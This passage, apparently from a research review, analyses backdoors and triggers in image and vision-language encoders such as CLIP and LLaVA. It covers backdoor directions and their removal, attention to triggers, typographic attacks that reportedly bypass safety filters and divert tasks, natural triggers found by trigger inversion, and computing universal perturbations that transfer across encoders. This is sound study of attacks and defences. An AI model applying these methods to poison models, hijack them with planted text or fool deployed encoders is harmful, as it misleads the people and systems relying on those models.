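The most detailed causal test so far used ordinary image classifiers, not CLIP. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) took backdoored ViT-B/16 models from a public collection and assumed full knowledge of each trigger. They ran pairs of images through a model, one clean and one with the trigger, and averaged the difference between the internal vectors at each layer. This average is a direction that represents the trigger inside the model.

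They then prevented the model from writing anything along that direction. With $\hat r$ as the direction, scaled to length 1, and $W$ as a weight matrix whose output is added to the token vectors, the new matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

The subtracted term is the component of the output along $\hat r$. They made this change to the layer that first embeds the image and to the output matrices of all attention and MLP layers. The results below are averages over 33 models whose backdoors worked on more than 90% of images before the change.

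| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered images given the target label | 97.7% | 6.7% |
| Triggered images given their correct label | 2.1% | 64.7% |
| Clean images given their correct label | 82.8% | 82.0% |

The attack success rate fell below 5% for every type of attack except one, a faint second picture blended into images from CIFAR-100.

The CIFAR-10 result suggests that the direction represents the trigger rather than the target class. If removing it stopped the attack only because the model could no longer predict the target class, clean accuracy would fall by nearly ten points, since the dataset has ten classes. It fell by 1.5 points on average. This alternative explanation is harder to rule out for the other two datasets. Losing one of 100 classes would lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 by less than a point, and the measured drop was 0.6. Losing one of 200 classes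 would lower accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by less than half a point, and the measured drop was 0.3.

Karayalçin and colleagues also added the direction to the internal vectors of clean images. When they added it at all tokens, 93.7% of the images received the target label, compared with 67.6% when they added it only at the class token. Subtracting it from triggered images was less effective, restoring the correct label for 53.8% when they changed all tokens and 21.3% when they changed only the class token. They did not tune the strength of the intervention, which can make a large difference.

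Repeating the test at each of the 12 layers showed when the trigger's information reached the class token. It usually arrived over two or three layers, and those layers varied by attack. Subtle triggers such as slight warping arrived earlier than fixed patterns such as patches. In a smaller transformer, DeiT-S, adding a patch's direction at the class token worked only in the last few layers, while adding a warping trigger's direction worked from about the middle layer onward. The late arrival of patches agrees with He and colleagues' finding that affected heads are concentrated in CLIP's last layer.

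But the two studies divide triggers differently. Karayalçin and colleagues found that a faint second picture covering the whole image still behaves more like a patch in the early layers. One part of that picture might show an ear and another a bow, so the model must detect different things at different positions. Warping, by contrast, leaves traces that the model can detect in each token separately. How a trigger reaches the output may therefore depend less on its size than on whether the same kind of cue appears everywhere.

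As a further check, Karayalçin and colleagues computed small adversarial perturbations to triggered images, at most 8 steps out of 255 per pixel, that changed the model's answer. Roughly 20% to 50% of the images returned to their original class. In the later layers, the perturbations moved the class token strongly against the trigger's direction, although they were computed without information about the trigger. Images that changed to another wrong class showed nearly the same movement, so part of it may reflect leaving the target class.

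### Feature assimilation in the text encoder

In text encoders, a trigger can make the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt nearly alike. *Assimilation Matters* calls this feature assimilation. Its researchers measured it with the average cosine similarity between token vectors. For a prompt with $N$ tokens whose vectors are $x_1, \dots, x_N$, this is

$$\text{Sim} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

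In a comparison of 375 ordinary prompts with 375 triggered ones on CLIP and two related models, SigLIP and LongCLIP, the triggered prompts consistently scored higher, typically around 0.8.

The researchers attribute this to attention. In the prompt "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" is the trigger, a clean encoder directs most attention to the token that marks the start of every prompt. The backdoored encoder directs it to "zzzz" instead. Tokens become more alike if they all take most of their new content from the same source.

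Suppose, for example, that a prompt has three tokens: the trigger, "man" and "glasses". Their value vectors, which hold the content a head can pass on from each token, are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. If each token attended only to itself, the head's outputs would be these same vectors. Each output would have a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with the other two, so Sim would be 3/9, or about 0.33.

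Now let "man" and "glasses" each give 80% of their attention to the trigger and 20% to themselves, while the trigger still attends only to itself. The outputs are $(1,0,0)$, $(0.8,0.2,0)$ and $(0.8,0,0.2)$. The trigger's cosine similarity to each of the others is 0.97, and "man" and "glasses" have a similarity of 0.94. The formula counts every pair twice, which gives

$$\text{Sim} = \frac{3 + 2\,(0.97 + 0.97 + 0.94)}{9} \approx 0.97$$

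But this can't be the full explanation, because most attention in a clean encoder also goes to a single token, the start token, and the same arithmetic would seem to make ordinary prompts just as uniform. The difference must lie in the favoured token's value vector. Suppose the start token takes the trigger's place in the example, with the same attention weights but a value vector of only $(0.1,0,0)$. The outputs become $(0.1,0,0)$, $(0.08,0.2,0)$ and $(0.08,0,0.2)$, and Sim falls to 0.53. Although 80% of the attention still goes to the first token, the words keep most of their differences.

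### What the proposition assumes and proves

*Assimilation Matters* proves that a triggered prompt has higher token similarity than an ordinary one, assuming this difference in value vectors. In the proof, $R_{mn}$ is the dot product of the value vectors of tokens $m$ and $n$, $t$ is the token that receives most of the attention, and $\epsilon$ is the attention to all other tokens divided by the attention to $t$. In the example above, $\epsilon$ is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

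The proposition assumes that $\epsilon$ is much smaller than 1, and smaller still for triggered prompts. It also assumes that $R_{mn}/R_{tt}$, for tokens other than $t$, is of order $1/\epsilon$ in ordinary prompts but of order 1 in triggered ones. That is, the start token passes on little compared with the words around it, while the trigger passes on about as much as they do. From these assumptions, the proof derives that the similarity between two outputs of a head falls short of 1 by an amount of order $\epsilon$ in an ordinary prompt and $\epsilon^2$ in a triggered one, so the triggered outputs should be more alike.

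The argument is plausible for a single head, but it guarantees the inequality only when $\epsilon$ is small enough, because statements about order leave out constant factors. The predicted gap can also be small. If the start token's value vector in the example has length 0.5, which matches the assumed ratio of $1/\epsilon = 4$, Sim is 0.91, compared with 0.97 for the trigger. The written proof also treats some terms as being of order $\epsilon^2$ when its assumptions make them of order $\epsilon$, but those terms cancel when the cosine is computed, so the conclusion for one head still holds.

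The last step of the proof, from one head to a whole layer, is weaker. It uses a lemma that assumes attention changes each token vector only slightly. If so, the similarity between tokens after the layer depends mainly on their similarity before it, and the head's outputs have little influence. The proposition therefore explains why attention to the trigger could produce assimilation, but doesn't establish that this effect accounts for the measured value of around 0.8.

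The experiments don't settle the causal question either. During backdoor training, attention shifted to the trigger and token similarity rose at almost the same time, which the researchers call a "strong correlation". They also trained backdoored models with a penalty on token similarity. With the strongest penalty, the attack still succeeded 97.5% of the time, and their detector, which searches for inputs that cause assimilation, still flagged about 97% of the models. Either the backdoor was hard to separate from assimilation, or the penalty was too weak to do it.

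### Attention sinks and constant activations

In a clean encoder, the start token acts as an attention sink, a token that attracts much of the attention regardless of the input. Attention sinks are common in transformers, and the term is associated with work on language models by Xiao and colleagues (2024). The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. Placing the weight on a token with a short value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output.

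Many transformers also have a few internal values that are far larger than the rest and nearly the same for every input. These often occur at the same tokens as attention sinks, and they work roughly like a fixed offset that later layers depend on. Removing them can badly damage a model, even though they carry almost no information about the input.

Like triggers, attention sinks and constant activations are input-agnostic, but they do not change the answer by themselves. They are present for every input, including those the model handles correctly, whereas a trigger changes the output compared with the same picture or sentence without it. The class token's starting vector in the decomposition above is an extreme case of a constant, since it adds the same term to every image embedding before scaling. It may favour some class descriptions over others, but it does so equally for all images,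 so it can't explain why one photo of a dog is classified as a banana.

Mean-ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average over clean images, can distinguish components that carry a trigger's signal from components whose contribution is constant. It removes the trigger's signal, because the average doesn't contain it, but changes nothing if the contribution is constant, however large its values are. Strong attention to one token is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor unless the output also changes when that token is added or blocked.

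### Does attention to the trigger cause the effect?

Research on language models has found the same shift of attention. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined BERT, a text model, after backdoor training on sentiment classification. Attention concentrated on the trigger's tokens only when the input contained the trigger, most clearly in the 1% of heads with the strongest concentration. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that certain heads develop abnormally similar attention patterns when a trigger is present. Its method adjusts suspicious heads to resemble safe ones and fine-tunes them, which reportedly removes the backdoor while preserving normal performance. This is some evidence that the attention patterns help cause the backdoor behavior, although fine-tuning may change more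 than those patterns.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested attention more directly in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*. They planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5 by fine-tuning only the adapter, the small network that converts the image encoder's output into tokens for the language model. Half of their 3,000 training examples contained a trigger. In the middle layers of the backdoored language model, image tokens that carried the trigger drew attention away from the user's text, both when the trigger was a patch and when it covered the whole image.

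When Zhang and colleagues spread the attention evenly over all image tokens, the backdoor effect disappeared. Suppressing only the tokens with unusually high attention also stopped the backdoor and preserved the rest of the image's meaning. They conclude that the shift in attention is a cause of the backdoor behaviour. Suppressing the tokens is weak evidence for this, because it hides the trigger from later layers and would stop the backdoor whatever role attention played. Spreading the attention is stronger evidence, because it removes only the extra weight and leaves the trigger's pixels and tokens in place.

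These results apply to the language part of a vision-language model, and the encoder may work differently. When Zhang and colleagues altered the pixels of triggered images instead, the attack success rate barely fell for LLaVA but fell considerably for a CLIP model trained from scratch on poisoned data. They conclude that LLaVA's backdoor depends on how image and text tokens interact rather than on low-level visual features of the trigger.

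## Do encoders that nobody attacked have triggers of their own?

A word written on an object can decide how CLIP classifies the object, even when nobody is known to have attacked the model. This is the best-supported natural trigger reported so far. Researchers have also reported a birthday cake picture that recurs in a public training set and may act as a trigger, and an artificial "word" that makes CLIP's text encoder ignore the rest of a prompt. Both reports rely on patterns computed by optimisation, so it is harder to say what they mean for ordinary inputs.

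### Written words

Two months after OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described neurons (single units of the network) that respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. One neuron responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed using written words to attack it. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, calls these typographic attacks. Another neuron responded to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs, and by activating it the researchers could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank.

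Handwritten text also worked. The model classified an apple with a note reading "iPod" as an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. In an example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times scored 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat".

This is unsurprising because CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, and the writing on a book cover, shop sign or package often repeats words from the caption. Recognising "iPod" on a box therefore helps the encoder match the picture to its text.

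More recent encoders still have the weakness, though to very different degrees. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested 99 of them on 1,162 photographs, each showing an everyday object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. Each encoder chose between two descriptions, one naming the object and one naming the word. Accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than on copies of the same photographs in which the word had been painted over in the colour of the note.

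| Encoder | Training data | Accuracy, word painted over | Accuracy, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/14, larger input images | OpenAI's | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B (public web data) | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | WebLI (Google's web data) | 99.2% | 81.4% |

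OpenAI's encoders matched 60% to 66% of the photographs to the written word instead of the object, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Among encoders that scored over 90% on the clean copies, the average was about 31%.

These percentages resemble attack success rates, but they come from an easier test. In ordinary zero-shot classification with 1,000 classes, the word would have to outscore every other class as well as the right one. The test also provides little evidence about whether any single word works on nearly every picture, because each of the 206 words appears, on average, in fewer than six of the 1,162 photographs.

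### Why some encoders are more vulnerable

The training data makes a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 encoders that the OpenCLIP project had trained in the same way on different datasets, and accuracy with the word visible ranged from 68% to 92%. One dataset was a filtered version of CommonPool, a pool of web data, and kept only the pairs whose image and caption OpenAI's ViT-L/14 judged to be similar. The encoder trained on it scored 71%, compared with 89% for the encoder trained on the unfiltered pool. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passed on the older model's susceptibility. A plausible mechanism is that a model that responds to text gives a high similarity score to a picture displaying the words of its caption, so the filter favours such pictures.

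Some encoders may seem robust only because they read poorly, since an encoder that can't recognise handwriting can't be misled by it. Two results fit this explanation. Vulnerability rose with more training data, as the encoder trained on the large version of the DataComp dataset scored 80% and the one trained on the extra-large version scored 68%. Transformers that divide the image into smaller squares, and so pick up finer detail, also tended to do worse. The number of parameters showed no clear relationship with vulnerability. The training loss may matter, because SigLIP encoders, which judge each image–caption pair separately instead of picking the right caption out of a batch, averaged 76%, while CLIP encoders trained on the same data averaged 69%.

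### Does the word erase the object?

A photograph of an apple with an "iPod" note does contain the word "iPod". The description "an apple with a note that says iPod" might match it better than either "apple" or "iPod" alone, and a test that offers only those two labels can't show whether the encoder still represents the apple.

Results for LLaVA suggest that the encoder still preserves information about the object when a word in the image misleads it. All the LLaVA versions in the *SCAM* test use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 for larger images, which scored 34% by itself. When asked to choose between the object and the word, the LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were right in 58% of cases, and the 34-billion-parameter model was right in 85%. A larger language model can't recover information that the encoder has discarded, so the encoder's output must still contain enough to identify most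 of the objects. (LLaVA reads the vectors of the individual image squares, not CLIP's final embedding, so the embedding itself may preserve less.) BadVision, the planted attack by Liu and Zhang, removes more of this information, since it gives a triggered image almost the same internal features as the attacker's target picture.

Among the other vision-language models in the test, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters fell from 99% to 52%. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, lost 8 points, and GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 3. Because of their age, these two models' scores are a poor guide to current commercial systems. Westerhoff and colleagues also gave LLaVA an encoder that had resisted written words better, keeping the language model and the training the same. Robustness did not clearly improve, and overall performance fell. They call the experiment preliminary.

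### The heads that carry the text

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about written words to CLIP's class token. They first split each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Some features respond to pictures that look alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats. Others respond to pictures that share only similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor".

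To measure how much a feature depends on text, they add words at known positions in unlabelled images and calculate what would happen if the head attended more to each square of the picture. Let $a_j$ be the head's attention to square $j$, and $g_j$ the degree to which the content of that square matches the feature. The feature's total activation is then $b = \sum_j a_j g_j$. If $s_j$ is the raw attention score, before the head converts its scores into weights that add up to 1, the effect of raising it is

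$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b)$$

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a square with lettering, which matches the feature at 1.0, and a square of cat fur, which matches it at 0.2. The activation is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The effect is 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.6) = 0.2 for the lettering and 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.2 for the fur. Liu and colleagues set negative effects to zero, average the rest separately over the squares with and without text, and take the text's share of the total, which is 100% in this example. They classify a head as text-reading if its features have unusually high shares for its layer.

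A second measure, the Clarity Score, is the average similarity among the images that activate a feature. A low score is supposed to indicate that the feature responds to lettering, because the images have little else in common. The score may be unreliable, though, because it relies on CLIP's own embeddings, and text moves those embeddings, which is why typographic attacks work.

The strongest evidence comes from an intervention, which doesn't require either measure to be perfect. In the heads they had selected, Liu and colleagues moved the class token's attention away from the image squares and to the class token itself. Accuracy under typographic attack improved by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four test sets, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1%. The word's influence must therefore pass largely through those heads, at least where the improvement was large. *Dyslexify*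 (2025) had already proposed a defence that finds and suppresses the responsible components without retraining the model.

Planted patches also act mainly through attention heads, so a written label may reach the embedding by a similar route. Confirming this would require comparing the two in the same model.

### Is a written word a backdoor?

Written words nearly meet the four conditions that Tao and colleagues set for a backdoor. The encoders work normally without the word, the word causes a predictable error, and a person looking at the photograph still sees a clock, not a taxi. The fourth condition is that the trigger works on most inputs. OpenAI's encoders meet it in the two-way test if the results for all the words are combined, but the average encoder does not.

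An ordinary backdoor has one trigger and one target, whereas every written word CLIP can recognise is a trigger, with the word's meaning as its target. The closest planted equivalent is the corner-picture attack by Lin and colleagues, which also allows a new target for each input. Lin and colleagues had to poison training data to get this behaviour reliably, while CLIP learned its response to writing from ordinary captions.

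### The birthday cake in Conceptual Captions

Huang and colleagues came across the birthday cake while searching Conceptual Captions for suspicious training examples with a detector that ranks images by how isolated their embeddings are. They checked the top-ranked images by hand. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", which had replaced the original pictures but kept their captions. Others were similar-looking pictures that shared the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These appear 798 times, making up about 0.03% of the data, which is three times the poisoning rate at which the standard patch attack succeeded.

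Huang and colleagues suspected that the cake had become a natural trigger. To test this, they used trigger inversion, a search for a pattern that drives images towards a given target. With $x'$ as the image after the patch formula has added pattern $\delta$ through mask $m$, $f$ as the image encoder and $z$ as the embedding of the cake caption, the search is

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; -\cos\big(f(x'),\,z\big) + \alpha\,\lVert m\rVert_1 + \beta\,\big(TV(m) + TV(\delta)\big)$$

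The first term pulls the altered images towards the caption. (The paper prints it without the minus sign, which would push them away.) The second term penalises a large mask. $TV$, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the third term favours smooth shapes over scattered dots.

The resulting patterns showed a recognisable cake. When added to ImageNet test images, the pattern computed for Huang and colleagues' own model had a success rate of 92.38%. They repeated the search on a ResNet-50 model released by OpenCLIP, and the pattern from that search had a success rate of 98.92%. They conclude that the cake is an unintentional backdoor and that a popular public model has learned it.

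### What the cake experiment leaves open

A successful search doesn't prove that the repeated pictures created a trigger. Tao and colleagues found working triggers in every ordinary model they searched, so a pattern might exist for the cake caption even if the dataset contained only one such cake. As a control, Huang and colleagues repeated the search twice with the caption "a photo of great white shark". The resulting patterns succeeded on only 45.37% and 13.09% of images.

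The gap is large, but the two searches differed in more than the number of training pictures. The cake search started with a picture of a cake as the pattern and the mask set to 1 everywhere, so at first the cake completely replaced every image. The shark search started with random pixels. The starting point evidently matters, since two random starts gave results 32 percentage points apart. Starting the shark search from a photograph of a shark would have made the comparison fairer.

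The targets also differ in difficulty. ImageNet includes tiger sharks and hammerheads, so a pattern that makes everything look like a shark can still miss the great white class. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they counted successes for the birthday cake target, but ImageNet has no such class, so they presumably added the cake caption as an extra option. It would then have had no close competitor.

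They give no figure for how much of the image the final pattern covers, which also matters. If a large cake hides most of the original picture, a person might answer "cake" too, and the pattern would not count as a backdoor.

The count of 798 is for the three-million-image version of Conceptual Captions, but OpenCLIP trained the released model on CC12M, a related dataset of about 12 million images. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the cake pictures occur there. Both datasets come from the web, so they could well share these pictures. But if the pictures are rare in CC12M, the search reached 98.92% on the released model without much help from repeated cakes, and the 92.38% on the other model would no longer be evidence that repetition matters.

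The repeated cakes also might not work like poisoned examples. Unlike images with a checkerboard pasted on, the cake pictures show a cake and have a correct caption. Nothing in them trains the encoder to let a cake outweigh a dog or a bridge in the same image. They also share one caption, whereas Carlini and Terzis varied their captions so that the image encoder would have to change.

On the other hand, these pictures appeared very often in training. Huang and colleagues made 30 passes through the data, so 798 copies amount to nearly 24,000 exposures, compared with 9,000 in the basic experiment by Carlini and Terzis. An encoder could memorise the picture and respond unusually strongly to parts of it.

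The most direct test would be to train the same model without the cakes and repeat the search. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues removed the most isolated 10% of images from poisoned versions of the dataset and retrained CLIP on the rest. The removal probably took out most of the cakes, which had ranked near the top of the list, but the researchers don't report searching the retrained models for a cake trigger. A simpler check would be to paste a small copy of one of the original cake pictures onto other images and count how many the model labels as cakes.

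### A vector that overrides the prompt

The remaining case concerns text encoders. *Assimilation Matters* presents a detector for backdoors planted in them, and the detector also found something that behaved like a backdoor in OpenAI's official CLIP.

The detector doesn't look for a word. A text encoder begins by converting each token of the prompt into a vector from a fixed list, and the detector inserts one additional vector, $v$, directly after the token that marks the start. It then adjusts the numbers in $v$ to minimise a loss over 4,000 sample prompts. For one prompt $P$, the loss is

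$$L(v) = -\sum_{i,j}\cos(\hat x_i,\hat x_j) + \lambda\cos\big(f(P\oplus v),\,f(P)\big) + \gamma\cos\big(f(P\oplus v),\,f_{\text{anchor}}(P\oplus v)\big)$$

Here $P\oplus v$ is the prompt with the vector inserted, and $\hat x_i$ is the encoder's output for token $i$ of that prompt. The encoder under test is $f$, and $f_{\text{anchor}}$ is a reference encoder that the developers assume is clean.

The first term rewards feature assimilation, the tendency of a triggered prompt's tokens to become nearly alike. The second rewards a large change in the prompt's meaning, measured by the difference between the outputs with and without the vector. The third rewards vectors that make the tested encoder and the clean reference respond differently, as expected if an attacker has altered the tested encoder.

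For the official CLIP, the third term probably has no effect. The usual reference encoder is the official CLIP itself, and comparing a model with itself gives a similarity of 1 whatever the vector is. Unless the developers substituted another reference, the search was only looking for a vector that makes tokens alike and changes the output. The first term also dominates the formula as printed. A ten-token prompt has 100 pairs of tokens, so that term can reach −100, while the second can contribute at most 0.1 in either direction if $\lambda$ is 0.1. (The paper gives $\lambda$ as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another.)

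To see what the vector does, the developers added it to prompts for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses a CLIP text encoder to process them. They did this with Textual Inversion, which lets a user add a made-up word to such a generator by supplying a vector for it. Very different descriptions then produced nearly identical images. The developers call this a natural backdoor feature and attribute it to an inherent weakness of the model, similar to universal perturbations in image classifiers.

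### How common is the effect?

The evidence for the official model is a set of example images, with no success rate. But the detector's error counts give a rough idea of how often such vectors occur in related encoders. In one experiment, the developers tested 300 backdoored CLIP text encoders and 300 that they had only fine-tuned on ordinary captions. The reported precision of 87.3% and recall of 91.67% correspond to 275 correct detections and 40 false alarms.

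In each of those 40 clean encoders, the search found a powerful vector that raised an alarm. To do so, the vector had to bring the average similarity between tokens above 0.8 on at least 99% of the test prompts, and make the cosine similarity between the new and original outputs negative on at least 95% of them. It also had to pass a check intended to screen out natural features, so more than 40 clean encoders may have had vectors that met the first two requirements.

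But all 300 encoders started from the same CLIP model, so these 40 discoveries are not independent. The detector raised no false alarms for 300 clean versions of SigLIP. SigLIP may lack such vectors, or the search may be worse at finding them there; the detector also missed about a fifth of the backdoors planted in SigLIP.

Another result suggests that natural vectors are easy to reach in CLIP. When the developers searched backdoored encoders using only the first two terms of the loss, without the third, they detected none of the planted triggers. The search may have ended at natural vectors instead, or it may have failed for another reason.

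### Could anyone type it?

A text encoder's user can enter only tokens from its vocabulary, each of which has a fixed vector. The search can set $v$ to any values, and nothing in the loss keeps $v$ close to the vectors of real tokens. By contrast, a typical universal perturbation for images has a size limit, and the perturbed image is still one that someone could upload.

The vector that the detector recovers from a backdoored model stands in for a real string that the attacker trained the model to respond to. The official CLIP may have no string with the same effect as its recovered vector, and *Assimilation Matters* doesn't report a search for one.

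Single-token triggers would be easy to check for. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so a researcher could insert each one into a few hundred prompts and see whether any of them makes the outputs converge. Testing every pair of tokens would be much harder, since there are about 2.4 billion, and longer strings would need a guided search. Tao and colleagues found natural triggers in ordinary text models, so it would not be surprising if some string had a weaker version of the effect in CLIP. For now, the result shows that the encoder has an unstable region in its input space, but it does not show that any text reaches that region.

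### Ranking the three cases

The evidence is by far the strongest for written words. The photographs show real objects and real handwriting, the test covers 99 encoders, each image has a clean counterpart, and intervening on particular heads reduces the effect. The cake comes next because its patterns are at least images and their success rates were measured in two models, but it is still a conjecture that repeated training pictures caused the effect. The text vector is the weakest evidence of a trigger in ordinary inputs, though it is more convincing as evidence that a clean encoder has internal weak points.

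The order is the same for ease of use. A typographic attack requires no access to the model and, in OpenAI's words, "no more technology than pen and paper". *Dyslexify* lists work in which text in images bypassed the safety filters of vision-language models, diverted them from their tasks or led image generators to produce harmful content. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, describes an earlier system, SceneTAP, which uses a language model to compose text that suits a scene and choose where to put it. The text looks natural to people and has misled vision-language models in physical settings. An attacker with only a pen has less control, and a small note works less well than a large one.

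Using the cake pattern takes more skill. An attacker would need a copy of the encoder, or perhaps a similar one, to compute the pattern, and could then add it to any image. The attacker would gain little, because the pattern's only target is a birthday cake. The pattern might push unrelated pictures to the top of an image search for cakes. The shark results suggest that the same method would be less reliable for a target the attacker chose.

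The text vector is useful only to someone who can bypass the tokeniser and feed vectors directly to the encoder. Services that accept typed prompts normally don't allow this. But people share Textual Inversion files for image generators, so an attacker could publish the vector in one. It would take effect only when a user loaded the file and included its made-up word in a prompt.

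## Can one small perturbation mislead an encoder on every image?

A single faint pattern can mislead CLIP encoders on most images, but not all. It can do this even to encoders that the attacker had no access to when computing it. The best-documented attack, X-Transfer by Huang and colleagues, reduced the zero-shot accuracy of nine such encoders by about three quarters on average.

### Computing a universal perturbation

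*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes how Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their perturbations one image at a time. The algorithm adds the current perturbation to an image and finds the smallest further change that makes the classifier mislabel it. It adds that change to the perturbation and, if the result is too large, shrinks it back to the permitted size. It keeps going through the sample this way until the perturbation fools the classifier often enough. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that perturbations at most 4% as large as the images fooled leading classifiers about 80% of the time or more. The perturbations also worked on other networks, especially those with a similar architecture.

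Attacks on encoders can do without class labels, because they can act on the embeddings directly. Let $f$ be the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder, $\delta$ the perturbation and $t$ a sentence that the attacker has chosen. The untargeted attack in Huang and colleagues' work looks for

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

and the targeted attack looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(t)\big)$$

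The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for an average over images. The untargeted version pushes each image's embedding away from its original position, in any direction. The targeted version pulls all the embeddings towards the embedding of one sentence.

Both versions have to keep every colour value within 12 steps of the original, on a scale of 0 to 255. The algorithm starts from random values and repeats one update for each batch of 1,024 images:

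$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta - \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big)$$

For the untargeted attack, $L$ is the average similarity in the first formula. Its gradient $\nabla_{\delta} L$ shows whether raising each value in the perturbation would raise or lower that similarity. Each update moves every value by $\eta$, half a step, in the direction that lowers $L$, however strong the effect is. The limit $\epsilon$ is 12 steps, so a value at 11.8 that would rise to 12.3 stops at 12. A value that starts at zero can reach the limit after 24 updates in the same direction. The whole computation takes one pass through ImageNet.

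Averaging over a batch favours patterns that work on many different images. A pattern that fools the encoder only on pictures of spotted dogs hardly affects the average over 1,024 mixed images.

### Choosing from a pool of encoders

An attacker who can't obtain the victim's encoder has to compute the perturbation on a substitute, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the victim's. With only one surrogate, the perturbation may exploit quirks that other encoders don't share. X-Transfer therefore draws on a pool of 16, 32 or 64 public encoders with different architectures, training data and training losses.

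Running every encoder in the pool at every update would be slow. X-Transfer uses only 4 encoders per update from the pool of 16, 8 from the pool of 32 and 16 from the pool of 64. It picks those with the highest scores, where the score of encoder $i$ is

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

$R_i$ is a running average of how well encoder $i$ has resisted the perturbation. In the untargeted attack, this resistance is the similarity between the encoder's embeddings of clean and perturbed images. The second term is a bonus for encoders that X-Transfer has rarely used, where $n_i$ is the number of times it has used encoder $i$ and $n$ is the total for all encoders.

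Suppose $n$ is 100. Encoder A has an average similarity of 0.5 after 40 uses, so its score is 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98. Encoder B has been easier to fool, with an average of 0.3, but X-Transfer has used it only 4 times. Its score is 0.3 + 1.52 = 1.82, which ranks it above A. As the counts grow, the bonuses shrink and X-Transfer increasingly favours the encoders that are hardest to fool. In the pool of 64, these were mostly vision transformers.

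With the pool of 16, using one encoder per update took 0.3 GPU-days, compared with 8.0 for using all of them, and the resulting perturbation was about as effective.

In Huang and colleagues' own comparison, most of X-Transfer's improvement over a single surrogate came from using a pool of encoders, although they call the measure of resistance the main reason for its success. With a single surrogate, the average success rate was 48.4%. Choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 raised it to 66.9%, and choosing them by score raised it to 69.2%, so random choice accounts for 18.5 of the 20.8 points gained.

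### Nine encoders outside the pool

Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on five of OpenAI's CLIP encoders and four encoders from other developers, none of which were in the pool. The success rate is the relative drop in zero-shot accuracy. The table shows averages over the nine encoders for four of the eight image datasets and for all eight together.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | ImageNet | All eight datasets |
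|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier attack (C-PGC) | 63.7% | 82.9% | 28.2% | 40.4% | 51.6% |
| One surrogate | 72.7% | 88.3% | 19.2% | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| Pool of 16 | 86.6% | 97.5% | 46.8% | 56.0% | 69.2% |
| Pool of 32 | 86.9% | 97.6% | 50.4% | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| Pool of 64 | 87.6% | 97.8% | 57.1% | 63.4% | 75.6% |

Suppose an encoder labels 75% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 27.5% of perturbed ones. Its relative loss is (75 − 27.5)/75, or 63.3%, which is about the result for the largest pool, yet it still labels more than a quarter of the perturbed images correctly.

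Random guessing among ten classes still gets about 10% right, which limits the relative loss to about 90%, so the 87.6% loss on CIFAR-10 is close to the maximum. STL10 also has ten classes, mostly the same ones, but the loss there was only 57.1%. This is probably because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and become very blurred when enlarged for the encoder, leaving less detail to counteract the perturbation. The average over eight datasets therefore depends a good deal on which datasets it includes.

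The nine "unseen" encoders also resembled some encoders in the largest pool. One was a small SigLIP encoder trained on Google's WebLI data, and the pool contained a larger SigLIP encoder trained on the same data. The other three non-OpenAI encoders had similarly close relatives in the pool. No encoder in the pool was trained on OpenAI's own dataset, but many shared architectures with OpenAI's five encoders. X-Transfer beat the earlier attacks on each of the nine, so close relatives can't explain its whole advantage, but they may explain some of the gain from enlarging the pool.

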